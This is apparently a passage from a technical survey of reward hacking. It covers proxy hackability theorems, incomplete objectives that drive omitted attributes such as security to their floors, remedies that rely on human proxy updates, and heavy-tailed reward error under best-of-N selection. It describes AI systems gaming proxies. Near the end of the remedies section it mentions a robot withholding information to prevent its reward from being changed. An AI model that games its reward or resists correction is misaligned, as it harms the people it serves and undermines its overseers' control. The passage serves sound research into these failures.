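A neural network falls between the two theorems. It can represent infinitely many policies, but if it has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of situations and actions, those policies contain no open set. Skalse and colleagues show that an imperfect proxy can be safe to optimize over some such sets but not others. Suppose A, B and C again have true returns of 1, 0.9 and 0, but the proxy gives A a return of 1 and ties B and C at 0. If the system can choose only A or some mixture of B and C, no reversal exists. If it can also mix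 A with C, it can switch from B to a policy that follows A one time in ten and C otherwise, which raises the proxy from 0 to 0.1 and lowers true utility from 0.9 to 0.1. To rely on such a proxy, a developer would have to know which mixtures the network can't represent.

### When the model of the environment is wrong

Some systems plan with a learned model that predicts the effects of their actions, and this model can be wrong even if the reward is right. The office assistant might plan with a simulation in which failed updates always undo themselves, and so choose risky updates over careful ones. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two such models exploitable if changing from one policy to another can raise the expected return under one model while lowering it under the other.

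The geometric proof doesn't carry over directly, because changing the model changes the visit counts, and the return is not linear in the model's probabilities. The paper instead uses the fact that, under any fixed model, a policy's return is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities. At each policy, each model has a direction in which the return rises fastest. If the two directions differ, a small step can raise one return and lower the other. If they agree throughout an open set, the models must rank all policies the same way, because of the properties of such functions. So on any set that contains an open set, two non-trivial models that rank policies differently are exploitable. The same argument gives Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 1 as a special case.

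For the finite case, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives an example with three policies where no pair of models is both unexploitable and non-equivalent, even though the visit counts don't lie on a line. However, every possible model in this example ranks the three policies in the same order, so a planner with a wrong model still picks the best one.

More usefully, the paper limits the size of the reversals. Suppose that the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and that for any situation and action the two models never differ by more than δ in the probability they give to any set of next situations. Then no switch can gain more than ε under one model and lose more than ε under the other, as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is no longer than

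H = ½ [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ].

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, H is 11 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps and the highest possible return is 100. The same one-percent error then allows reversals of almost 50 points in each direction. Some pairs of models reach this limit.

### Tiny reversals and reversals nobody meets

Theorem 1 doesn't establish how large the reversal is. For example, the policies whose true utility is within 0.001 of the best contain an open set, so any proxy that isn't trivial or equivalent to the true reward is hackable on them. But no switch among them can lower true utility by more than 0.001. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be unbounded, but they assume more about the environment. The uniform error limit from the previous section, however, rules out large reversals. If proxy and true returns never differ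 by more than ε, then the proxy's gain plus the loss in true utility can't exceed 2ε for any switch. Skalse and colleagues suggest relaxing the definition of hackability to ignore reversals that lower true utility by less than some threshold.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that a hackable proxy may still lead to a good policy. In the first example with A, B and C, the proxy with returns of 1, 0.2 and 0 is hackable, but A maximizes both it and true utility, so a perfect optimizer would have zero regret. Unhackability doesn't guarantee low regret either. A constant proxy is unhackable, but every policy maximizes it, including the worst policy. Even the robot whose owner asks it to clean two of three equally valuable rooms may leave the kitchen dirty, for a regret of 1.

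Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition of unhackability is "arguably too strict", mainly because it is symmetric. It counts a policy with low proxy return and high true utility as evidence of hackability, even if the optimizer would never have found that policy. Their example is a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change and so can't lose that benefit by washing them better. They make an exception for such policies when they are simple, because a system may find one early in training and do well. Its developers may then come to trust the proxy, and the system may get worse as optimization continues.

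Whether an optimizer meets a reversal depends on its path. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces that path through the space of visit counts, where the possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Steepest ascent on the proxy first moves in a straight line through the interior. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, true utility rises all along this line, even though reversals exist on every side of it. When the path hits a face, it has to turn and follow that face, and the new direction may lower true utility. The paper uses this geometry to derive a rule for stopping early.

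The training method matters too. Shang and colleagues find that under policy gradient, a wrong score usually does no harm if it is below the base policy's average score, since training favors outputs that score above average. The exception is an output that deserved the top score. For example, a reward model that ranks two terrible answers in the wrong order is hackable, but training normally steers the policy away from both.

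Experiments also show that optimizing a hackable proxy doesn't always lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect proxies by hand for several environments and found that optimizing them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Based on Theorem 1, all nine proxies were probably hackable.

Even so, Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and "so cannot be safely optimized". They extend this to narrow tasks. A reward for washing dishes is also a proxy for everything else the owner cares about, so the theorem applies there too. The conclusion is right if "safely" means with a guarantee that covers every policy. But it doesn't imply that optimizing a learned reward will usually do damage, as they acknowledge in their caveats. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then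 validating the policy before deploying it.

### Counting only a fall below a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call unhackability "clearly too restrictive" and propose a different test. They want a definition of hacking that excludes rewards nobody would have taken for a proxy, such as the negative of the true reward. Maximizing that lowers true utility, but it would be odd to call it hacking. They also want a threshold for hacking, since a mediocre result isn't necessarily a hacked one.

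They call a reward a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations the base policy reaches and the actions it takes there. They call the proxy hackable if some policy that maximizes it has lower true utility than the base policy. In one of their experiments, a program controls a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when everyone drives normally. But the cars optimized for average speed blocked a highway on-ramp, which kept highway traffic fast and left the cars behind them stuck. True reward, the negative of total commute time, fell from about −2,300 under the base policy to about −57,000.

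This definition fits ordinary usage better, and the correlation it requires also leads to a training penalty with a guarantee. But its benchmark is the base policy, so if that policy is poor, a system can lose most of the achievable utility without counting as hacking. The definition of a hackable proxy also considers only policies that maximize the proxy, so it doesn't cover a drop in true utility partway through training.

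The two definitions are closer than the dispute suggests, because whether a proxy is hackable always depends on the set of policies. If that set contains only the base policy and the policy that maximizes the proxy, the proxy is hackable exactly when the optimized policy has a higher proxy return and lower true utility than the base policy. Apart from ties and the correlation requirement, this is Laidlaw and colleagues' condition.

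Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use this two-policy set to show that their reward-repair method removes hacking in both senses. Once the optimized policy stops changing from one round of repairs to the next, it does at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes that humans compare every pair of trajectories the two policies can produce, that they judge by regret and without noise, and that the repaired reward agrees with all their judgments.

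## When does an incomplete objective drive utility down without limit?

A hackable proxy may barely reduce people's utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask when the loss must be large. They study incomplete proxies, which depend on only some of the things people care about. For example, a reward model is incomplete if nothing in the logs that the office's overseer reads depends on how secure the computers are.

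### The model

A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute that people care about. True utility U(s) is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of any attribute is better if the others stay the same. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Each attribute i also has a floor bᵢ, the lowest value it can take.

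The proxy is a continuous function of J attributes, where J < L, and is strictly increasing in each. A robot, which can stand for any AI system, starts in a feasible state and moves continuously through feasible states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing about its route except that the robot eventually brings the proxy as close as possible to its highest feasible value, or raises the proxy forever if there is no highest value. The robot controls every attribute, faces no uncertainty and never stops.

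In the office example, let s₁ measure how much of the software works and s₂ measure how secure the computers are. The proxy includes only s₁, which the assistant can raise by turning off protections that block some programs, and this lowers s₂.

### Omitted attributes go to their floors

According to Theorem 1, if the robot's path converges to a state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value in that state.

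Suppose the path converged to a state s* with an omitted attribute k above its floor. Since the proxy is continuous, no feasible state could have a higher proxy value than s*. If we lower attribute k by a small amount ε, the cost falls strictly below zero. Because C is continuous, we can then raise some mentioned attribute j by a small amount δ and stay feasible. The new state has a higher proxy value than s*, because the proxy ignores k and increases with j. This is a contradiction.

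The proof doesn't involve true utility, so it also applies to a proxy that tracks something nobody values, as Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). For the same reason, it doesn't show that the final state is bad. If security were worth very little, reducing it to its minimum might be the right choice.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell had described the effect informally in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and compared the result to the story of King Midas. In Theorem 1 this always happens, because the theorem assumes that every omitted attribute uses resources the robot could spend on a mentioned one. Without that competition, the robot has no reason to change the attribute. For example, reading the staff's mail doesn't help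 the assistant install software unless the mail contains a password it needs.

### A worked example

Let the office's true utility be U = 2 − e^(−s₁) − e^(−s₂), with the constraint s₁ + s₂ ≤ 2. The best feasible state is (1, 1). If the office starts there and the assistant maximizes s₁, it gives up one unit of security for each additional unit of working software.

| State (s₁, s₂) | Proxy | True utility | Regret |
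|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.26 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| (4, −2) | 4 | −5.4 | 6.7 |
| (7, −5) | 7 | −146 | 148 |

The loss accelerates because software becomes less valuable as the office gets more of it, while security becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer. At (4, −2), adding a little software raises utility by about 0.02 per unit, while giving up security to get it lowers utility by about 7.4 per unit.

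If an office instead starts at (0, 2), with very secure computers and little working software, the same optimization raises its utility from 0.86 to 1.26 before the decline begins.

The decline also depends on how low security can go. If the assistant has turned off every protection by the time s₂ reaches zero, it has no more security to trade. Optimization ends at (2, 0) with a utility of 0.86, so an office that started at (0, 0), where utility is 0, ends up better off. The decline depends on the shape of the utility function too. With U = s₁ + s₂, every state on the line s₁ + s₂ = 2 has a utility of 2, so an assistant that wastes nothing can trade away security forever without lowering utility.

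### The conditions for an unlimited fall

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimization u-costly if two things hold on every path the robot might take. When the proxy converges to its highest feasible value, or rises forever, the limit of true utility is at most u. When the proxy only keeps returning toward that value, the lower limit of true utility is at most u. Theorem 2 then reads:

Two conditions are equivalent. The first is that the set {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u} is compact for every number u. The second is that, for every number u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy based on fewer than L attributes, and every attribute k that the proxy omits, there is a number B such that optimizing the proxy is u-costly whenever b_k < B.

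Such a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its edges. The definition leaves out the floors, so the condition is about what would happen if attributes could fall forever. Under this condition, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worth less than u. In the office example, a utility of at least −10 requires both attributes to be above −2.5, and since they sum to at most 2, neither can exceed 4.5. With U = s₁ + s₂, by contrast, the feasible states worth at least 1 form an infinitely long strip.

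The proof that compactness leads to costly optimization reuses the trade from Theorem 1. For any u, compactness guarantees that some state has the highest proxy value among the feasible states with utility of at least u. Starting from that state, the robot can slightly lower an omitted attribute and raise a mentioned one if the floor is low enough. This gives a feasible state with a higher proxy value, and every such state must have utility below u. The robot ends up among those states because it keeps pushing the proxy toward its maximum. In the office example with u = 0, the starting state is about (2.66, −0.66), so any feasible state with more working software has negative utility.

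Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy and a path along which the proxy rises as far as it can while true utility keeps returning to u or above. This shows only that the guarantee does not hold for one incomplete proxy, and optimizing others may still do great damage.

The order of the conditions matters because B depends on u. For example, to bring the office's utility below −1,000, the floor under security must be lower than about −6.9. For any given set of floors, the loss is finite, because utility can't fall below its value with every attribute at its floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that the robot's states become "unboundedly undesirable in the limit", but that follows only if an omitted attribute has no floor. In that case, the argument holds for every u at once, and true utility goes to minus infinity. With floors, the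 theorem means that no single bound on the loss holds across all the worlds that satisfy the condition.

Proposition 1 gives conditions that are easier to check. Define the sensitivity of attribute i as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. The sets are compact if each attribute's sensitivity never increases as the attribute grows and tends to zero, if U and C are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and if ∂C/∂sᵢ never falls below some positive number. Sensitivity can shrink because people care less about further increases or because further increases cost more.

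The conditions hold in the office example, where the sensitivity of attribute i is e^(−sᵢ), but not for U = s₁ + s₂, where it is always 1. In the proof, far enough along any line of feasible states, each unit of resources moves from an attribute where it was worth more than some number a in utility to one where it is worth less than a smaller number b. Utility then falls by at least a − b per unit, so the loss grows at least in proportion to the distance traveled.

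### The content-recommendation example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality. In the simulation, true utility rises, levels off and then falls. Whichever two attributes the proxy includes, true utility ends up below its starting level, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell attribute to Theorem 2.

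Utility declines in the example, but only by a limited amount. Because the squares add up to at most 100, each attribute stays between −10 and 10, and utility can't fall below −20. The robot stays well above that minimum. If the proxy is the sum of its two attributes, it peaks when each is about 7.1 and the other two are zero, which gives a true utility of 14.1. The best possible utility is 20, with all four attributes at 5.

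The fall stops there because pushing diversity below zero would increase its square, using up resources instead of freeing them. Theorem 2 doesn't apply because the model requires a strictly increasing cost function, and this one decreases as negative values rise toward zero. To fix this, let an attribute cost its square when it is above ½ and sᵢ − ¼ when it is below, so that each further unit taken from a negative attribute frees one unit of resources. Utility is then about −80 when diversity and well-being are both at −50, and about −1,935 when both are at −1,000.

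### Is the compactness condition reasonable?

Neth, a philosopher, objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a lower bound. If utility never falls below some u, then every state that satisfies C(s) ≤ 0 is worth at least u. Without floors, the set of those states is unbounded, so it isn't compact.

Rescaling the office's utility U to 1/(1 + e^(−U)) puts every value between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of any two states. The assistant acts as before and reaches the same states, but the move from (1, 1) to (7, −5) now lowers utility from 0.78 to almost 0. Compactness fails even though only the utility scale has changed.

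The scale still matters, because in decision theory it determines which risks are worth taking. Suppose the office must choose between (2, 0) for certain and a gamble that leads to (7, −5) with some probability and otherwise to (1, 1). With the original utility, it should refuse the gamble if the probability of (7, −5) exceeds 0.27%. With the rescaled utility, it should accept the gamble at any probability up to almost 10%. Whether the loss is "unbounded" therefore depends on how people would weigh catastrophic risks, and we can't infer that from how they rank guaranteed outcomes.

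Neth also objects that compactness doesn't imply that optimization does any harm. In his example, attributes x and y can't be negative and must satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. True utility is x + y, and the proxy is x. Optimization ends at about (4.25, 0). Compactness holds for both of his starting points, but utility falls from 6 to 4.25 when optimization starts at (3, 3) and rises from 4 to 4.25 when it starts at (2, 2).

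Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance. Some omitted attribute must be above its floor at the start, and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its floor must be worse than the starting state. If this is true, Theorem 1 implies that a robot whose path converges leaves people worse off than they were at the start. The condition holds at (3, 3) and fails at (2, 2). It depends only on how people rank states, so the change of scale doesn't affect it, but it also doesn't determine the size of the loss. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that in every state with the highest feasible utility, some omitted attribute is above its floor. This is enough to make regret positive. In Neth's example, the best feasible utility is 6.64, so regret is about 2.40 from either starting point.

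Actual Balance is the more useful condition for someone deciding whether to use such a system. An office can ask whether any amount of working software would make up for having no security, but would find it much harder to describe its utility function at extremes nobody has experienced. Neither condition can be used to predict how soon the decline begins, since the model doesn't restrict the robot's route.

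### Proxies that mention everything

A proxy can include every attribute people care about and still get the trade-offs wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that are continuous and strictly increasing in all of these attributes, in a world where the set of feasible states is bounded. The frontier is the set of feasible states from which no attribute can rise unless another falls. The paper proves that a proxy of this kind can bring true utility to η or below, under any sufficiently powerful optimizer, exactly when some state on the frontier has true utility η or less.

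If both attributes in the office example have a floor of −5, the frontier includes (7, −5), where true utility is −146. Maximizing the proxy s₁ + 0.99s₂ leads to that point even though it weights the attributes almost equally, because the assistant can exchange security for software at a rate of one to one and so always prefers a little more software. In this example, getting the proxy's curvature right matters far more than getting its weights right. Maximizing −e^(−s₁) − 0.5e^(−s₂), which has diminishing returns but gives security only half the weight it deserves, leads to about (1.35, 0.65), with a true utility of 1.22 and a regret of 0.04.

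Cross and colleagues prove that harmful proxies exist but don't estimate how often training would produce one. The loss is also limited because the feasible set is bounded. True utility can reach its lowest feasible value only if the set contains a state that, compared with any other state, is higher on some attribute and lower on another. They find such a set possible but "not terribly natural".

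### Workers, contracts and limited losses

Economists had already studied incomplete objectives in employment. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a worker who divides attention among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Teachers paid according to their students' test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking. A factory worker paid per item may produce more items but at lower quality, or take poor care of the machines.

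In the main version of their model, the worker's cost depends only on the total attention spent on all tasks, so higher pay for one task draws attention away from the others. The harder it is to measure the competing tasks, the weaker the incentive for the measurable one should be. The best contract may be a fixed wage that doesn't depend on measured performance, but only if people do some work without incentive pay. The closest equivalent in reinforcement learning is a constant reward, which provides no training signal and so leaves the base policy unchanged.

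Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this idea to AI systems. A system divides a fixed budget of effort among N dimensions of quality, of which its evaluators check only K. It weights the evaluators' scores by λ and what its designers want by 1 − λ. Wang and Huang prove that no unchecked dimension gets more effort than it should, and that total value is below the maximum possible.

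The shortfall has a limit because effort can't be negative. Suppose two dimensions matter equally, the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the budget is 10. An even split gives a total of 4.47, and a system that spends everything on the checked dimension still achieves 3.16. In the office example, the assistant could do far more damage because it could take security below zero and spend what it gained.

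Wang and Huang also argue that hacking gets worse "without bound" as systems gain more tools, because each pair of interacting tools adds a dimension to check. If all pairs interact, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools at least 5,050. Evaluators who can run only a fixed number of checks per tool will therefore cover a shrinking share of the dimensions. But it doesn't follow that the loss grows. Wang and Huang rely on their first proposition for that step, and it doesn't compare different levels of coverage. In the square-root example with many equally important dimensions, λ = ½ and evaluators who weight the checked dimensions correctly, the shortfall is about 5% when they check half the dimensions and 3.5% when they check a tenth, because a system with little to game spreads its effort more evenly.

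Employment contracts are incomplete for reasons that also apply to rewards. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, list several, including that nobody can think of every contingency and that writing them all down costs too much. People can still work under incomplete contracts because law, custom and the prospect of losing the job supply the missing terms. If a contract pays a mover for each box carried across a room and a vase is in the way, the mover walks around it. A robot rewarded for moving boxes has no such implied terms and ignores the vase. Implied terms act like high floors in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, so a mover may get a little careless with the furniture but won't smash it to save time.

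### Changing the proxy or limiting the robot

Parties to a contract sometimes leave gaps on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study a similar remedy for robots, in which a human regularly updates the proxy. They also study robots that don't change the attributes the proxy omits, and a combination of the two approaches. In all three cases they keep the compactness condition and also assume that U is concave, C is convex, and both are twice continuously differentiable.

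If the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its starting value, the human can define the proxy as true utility with those values filled in. Any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility, so optimizing the proxy can't do harm. Starting from (0, 0), the office assistant would raise s₁ to 2 and leave security at 0, for a utility of 0.86. It couldn't reach the best state, (1, 1).

The robot has to hold constant a long list of things that nobody has written down. Researchers have tried penalizing all changes to the world instead, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that any general rule of this kind is right, since nobody cares about the vase if the boxes contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need.

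Updating the proxy doesn't by itself guarantee a benefit, because the robot might destroy a great deal of security for a tiny gain in working software between two updates. By Proposition 3, a human who prepares for the worst should therefore switch the robot off immediately, for a gain of zero. To avoid this, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume an efficient robot, which changes no more than it needs to. It moves to a feasible state only if no other feasible state has at least as high a proxy value and every attribute at least as close to its starting value, with one attribute strictly closer.

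Theorem 3 applies if the J attributes in the proxy are strictly more sensitive than all the others and the proxy is again true utility with the omitted attributes fixed. Then, in some neighborhood of the starting state, every move by an efficient robot that raises the proxy also raises true utility, because the robot moves resources to attributes where they are worth more. Sensitivities change along the way, but the resulting error grows with the square of the distance moved while the gain grows in proportion to it, so the gain is larger for short moves.

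At (0, 2), for instance, software has a sensitivity of 1 and security only 0.14, so the human should choose s₁ as the proxy. Utility then rises until the office reaches (1, 1), where the sensitivities are equal and the human should stop the robot.

Proposition 4 gives a sufficient condition on how often the human can intervene. If the robot moves at a speed below ε and the human can intervene every δ units of time, the robot travels less than εδ between interventions. Improvement is guaranteed as long as every state within that distance lies inside the neighborhood from Theorem 3. A faster robot therefore needs more frequent intervention to keep the guarantee. A reviewer in the Alignment Newsletter found it interesting that the frequency matters even though the robot could reverse any change.

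Updates alone may not reach the best state. Add a third attribute to the office example, so that U = 3 − e^(−s₁) − e^(−s₂) − e^(−s₃), with the attributes summing to at most 3, and suppose the proxy can include only one attribute. At (0, 0, 3), utility is equally sensitive to the first two attributes, so no single attribute meets the theorem's condition. If the human chooses s₁ anyway, the robot might take resources from s₂, which would lower utility. The theorem therefore can't guarantee further improvement from this state, where utility is 0.95, although the best feasible state, (1, 1, 1), has a utility of 1.90.

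Combining updates with protection for omitted attributes solves this problem. At each step, the human gives the robot a proxy that contains only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot leaves the others unchanged. In the three-attribute example, the robot first balances s₁ and s₃ and reaches (1.5, 0, 1.5), with a utility of 1.55. It then balances s₁ and s₂, which raises utility to 1.83, and further steps approach 1.90. This procedure always converges to the best feasible utility (Proposition 5). When all sensitivities are equal and the robot has used all the resources, no small trade raises utility, and because U is concave and C is convex, no distant state can be better either.

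Neth objects that this remedy requires what people lacked in the first place. Any attribute might need to go into the proxy at some point, so people must be able to measure all of them, and working out sensitivities requires knowing true utility. This is a serious problem for Proposition 5 and a somewhat less serious one for choosing which attributes to put in the proxy, where the human needs to know only which ones matter most at the moment. But even that judgment has to cover attributes nobody has thought of, and the proxy still has to trade off its own attributes correctly. Neth sees more promise in stopping the optimization whenever true utility starts to fall, which requires knowing only whether it is rising or falling, though he notes that harm may appear late or have other causes.

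Every remedy that relies on updates also requires the robot to accept them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the robot must not hinder the human's ability to adjust the proxy, but their model assumes that it won't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a robot that predicts a change to its reward might withhold information to prevent the change.

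## What happens when the error in the reward is heavy-tailed?

The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model does harm because its proxy leaves out something people want. Even a reward model that covers everything people want could give some options the wrong score by chance. Whether stronger optimization then helps depends largely on how often the reward model makes very large errors.

The usual model is U = V + X, where U is the proxy reward, V is true utility and X is the error. The base policy supplies options at random, such as plans for installing software in the office. The optimizer discards every option with U below a threshold t and picks at random from the rest. A higher t means stronger optimization, and the quantity of interest is E[V | U ≥ t], the average true utility of the remaining options. Best-of-N sampling works much like this, since the best of 1,000 options usually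 lies in the top 0.3%.

### Two normal variables

Suppose that V and X are independent and that both follow a standard normal distribution. By symmetry, an option with a score of t has an average true utility of t/2, so half of any gain in the proxy is real. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 essay that grew into the paper by Kwa and colleagues, gives the general rule for jointly normal variables with mean zero:

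E[V | U = t] = t · Cov(U, V) / Var(U).

If the error has four times the variance of true utility, a fifth of the gain in proxy reward is a gain in true utility. The essay describes such a proxy as inefficient but not doomed.

In the equal case, keeping the top 1% of options raises average utility from 0 to 1.88, and keeping the top one in a million raises it to 3.50. Selecting on V directly would raise it to 2.67 and 4.95. Regret therefore grows from 0.78 to 1.45, and it keeps growing without limit as selection gets stricter. But true utility also grows without limit, so unbounded regret doesn't always mean that something has gone wrong.

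The even split comes from the shape of the normal distribution, which makes one extreme value much rarer than two moderate ones. For a total of 6, V = 3 with X = 3 is about 8,100 times as likely as V = 0 with X = 6. Heavy tails make an uneven split more likely than an even one. If both densities are proportional to e^(−√|x|), a total of 100 is about 63 times as likely to consist of 100 and 0 as of 50 and 50. A very high score then comes almost entirely from V or almost entirely from X, and if X has the heavier tail, it nearly always comes from X.

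### Why the tail matters more than the size of the error

Suppose half of the office's plans are worth 0 and the other half are worth 10. A plan worth 10 passes the threshold t if its error is at least t − 10, while a plan worth 0 needs an error of at least t. The mix of plans that pass depends only on how much more often errors reach t − 10 than t. The table shows the average true utility of the plans that pass for three kinds of independent error: a power law with P(X ≥ x) = 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, an exponential distribution with mean 5, and a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5.

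| Threshold t | Power-law error | Exponential error | Normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 11 | 9.99 | 8.81 | 9.68 |
| 20 | 8.89 | 8.81 | 9.99 |
| 100 | 5.78 | 8.81 | 10.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.08 | 8.81 | 10.00 |

The power-law error has a standard deviation of only 0.87, against 5 for the other two, and it gives the best result at a threshold of 11. But at a threshold of 100, a good plan needs an error above 90 to pass, and a worthless one needs an error above 100. Power-law errors above 90 are only 1.37 times as common as those above 100, so the good plan has little advantage. With exponential errors, the advantage is always a factor of e², or about 7.4, and with normal errors it grows without limit as the threshold rises.

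Kwa and colleagues prove two general theorems about this model. Their Theorem 5 gives conditions under which optimization achieves nothing in the limit:

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

V and X must be independent, and V must have a finite mean. X must be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. Subexponential means that for large x, the sum of two independent draws exceeds x about twice as often as a single draw does, because a large sum almost always comes from one large draw. The tail of V must also be light enough compared with the tail of X that t^p · P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero for some p > 1.

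The proof splits the possible values of V into four ranges. When V is small compared with t, the tail of X is so flat that a plan worth 3 is hardly more likely to pass than a plan worth 0, so selection leaves the distribution of V almost unchanged. The other three ranges contribute nothing in the limit. Very low values of V are rare to begin with, and a fairly large V combined with a fairly large X is rarer than one extreme X. Plans with V near t or above it each add about t to the total, but the condition with p > 1 makes them rare enough not to matter.

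Theorem 6 covers errors with very light tails. If the error X is independent of the true value V, P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, and V has a finite mean and no upper bound, then E[V | V + X > t] goes to infinity. This happens because plans worth less than some number c need at least one more point of error to exceed t than plans worth more than c + 1. As t grows, the chance of getting that extra point, given the rest, goes to zero. So the share of passing plans worth less than c also goes to zero, whatever c is.

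Exponential errors fall between the two theorems. If V is standard normal and the error is exponential with mean 1, average utility levels off at 1.

The theorems describe only the limit, so Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-N sampling with N up to 65,536. When the error had a finite standard deviation, they gave true utility a standard deviation twice as large. With normal error, true utility kept rising. With log-normal or Student t-distributed error, both of which are heavy-tailed, it rose and then fell. The decline began when N was around 100 to 1,000 in five of these six cases, and much later in the sixth. With error from a Lévy distribution, whose tail is heavy enough to make its variance infinite, true utility never rose significantly above zero.

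Bounding the proxy reward doesn't prevent this. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studies rewards whose tails shrink at least as fast as e^(−x^θ), up to scale, which allows heavy tails when θ is below 1. It proves that the proxy reward under best-of-N grows no faster than about (ln N)^(1/θ), and concludes that best-of-N avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart, whereas a policy under a KL penalty can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence. But the proof bounds only the proxy reward. If θ = ½ and V is normally distributed, Theorem 5 still applies to threshold selection, and the gain in true utility still disappears.

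### Independent error can't make things worse than average

Error that is independent of utility never lowers average utility below that of the base policy, however heavy the error's tail. If the error has a fixed value x, the condition U ≥ t becomes V ≥ t − x, and discarding the lowest values of V can't reduce its mean. Since this holds for every x, it also holds on average.

For this reason, a reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected to the name "catastrophic Goodhart". The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model completely loses an old task when it learns a new one. Another part of the reply was that an average outcome might itself be terrible for a superintelligent system, since it could put the world into an arbitrary state. That worry is reasonable, but in that case the base policy is already dangerous, and the error in the reward adds nothing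 to the danger.

### What a high correlation allows

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the same model in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, but they keep the top fraction α of options by proxy score and ask whether the proxy still correlates with true utility among them. They call the result weak Goodhart if the correlation is near zero, which makes further optimization useless; strong Goodhart if it is negative; and infinite Goodhart if average true utility goes to minus infinity.

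The relative size of the error, ε, is the error's standard deviation divided by that of true utility. If the error is independent of true utility, the correlation between learned reward and true utility over all options is ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²), so a correlation of 0.99 corresponds to ε of about 0.14.

In the first case, the error is exponential and V is uniform between 0 and 1. Once the threshold exceeds 1, the correlation among the remaining options is exactly zero and average utility stays constant, at about 0.90 if the mean error is 0.1. When V and X are both normal, the correlation also tends to zero, but very slowly. It stays clearly positive as long as α is above roughly e^(−1/(2ε²)). For ρ = 0.99, that is one in 50 billion. Average utility keeps rising even when α is smaller than this.

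With power-law error and V again uniform, the correlation becomes negative. When a power-law quantity exceeds a given value, it does so on average by an amount proportional to that value. Suppose the density of the error falls like x^(−3.5) and the threshold is 2. Options worth 0 need an error of at least 2, and those that pass exceed the threshold by 1.33 on average, while options worth 1 need an error of at least 1 and exceed it by only 0.67. Among the options that pass, the worst therefore have the highest scores on average. As the threshold rises, average utility falls back toward 0.5, its value without selection. It doesn't fall below 0.5, even under "strong" Goodhart, because the error is independent of V.

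From the power-law case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb that selecting a fraction smaller than about ε can be counterproductive. By this rule, keeping fewer than the top 49% of options can be counterproductive when the correlation is 0.9, and the threshold falls to 14% when the correlation is 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

The rule is too strict even for the model it comes from, because it drops a constant. As long as α isn't too small, V falls short of its maximum by an average of about (α + σ²/α)/2, where σ is the standard deviation of the error. This shortfall is smallest when α = σ. Since a uniform V has a standard deviation of 0.29, a correlation of 0.99 makes σ about 0.04, so utility peaks when the optimizer keeps the top 4%, which is later than the rule suggests. If the density of the error falls like x^(−5), average utility is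 about 0.92 at 14% and 0.96 at 4%. It then declines slowly, to 0.71 at one in 59,000 and 0.57 at one in 7 million.

The rule is much less accurate when true utility also has a heavy tail. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the error and true utility both follow power laws and ε is 1/256. Under the rule, one would keep at least 0.4%, but strong Goodhart appears only when the fraction kept falls to about one in 4 million.

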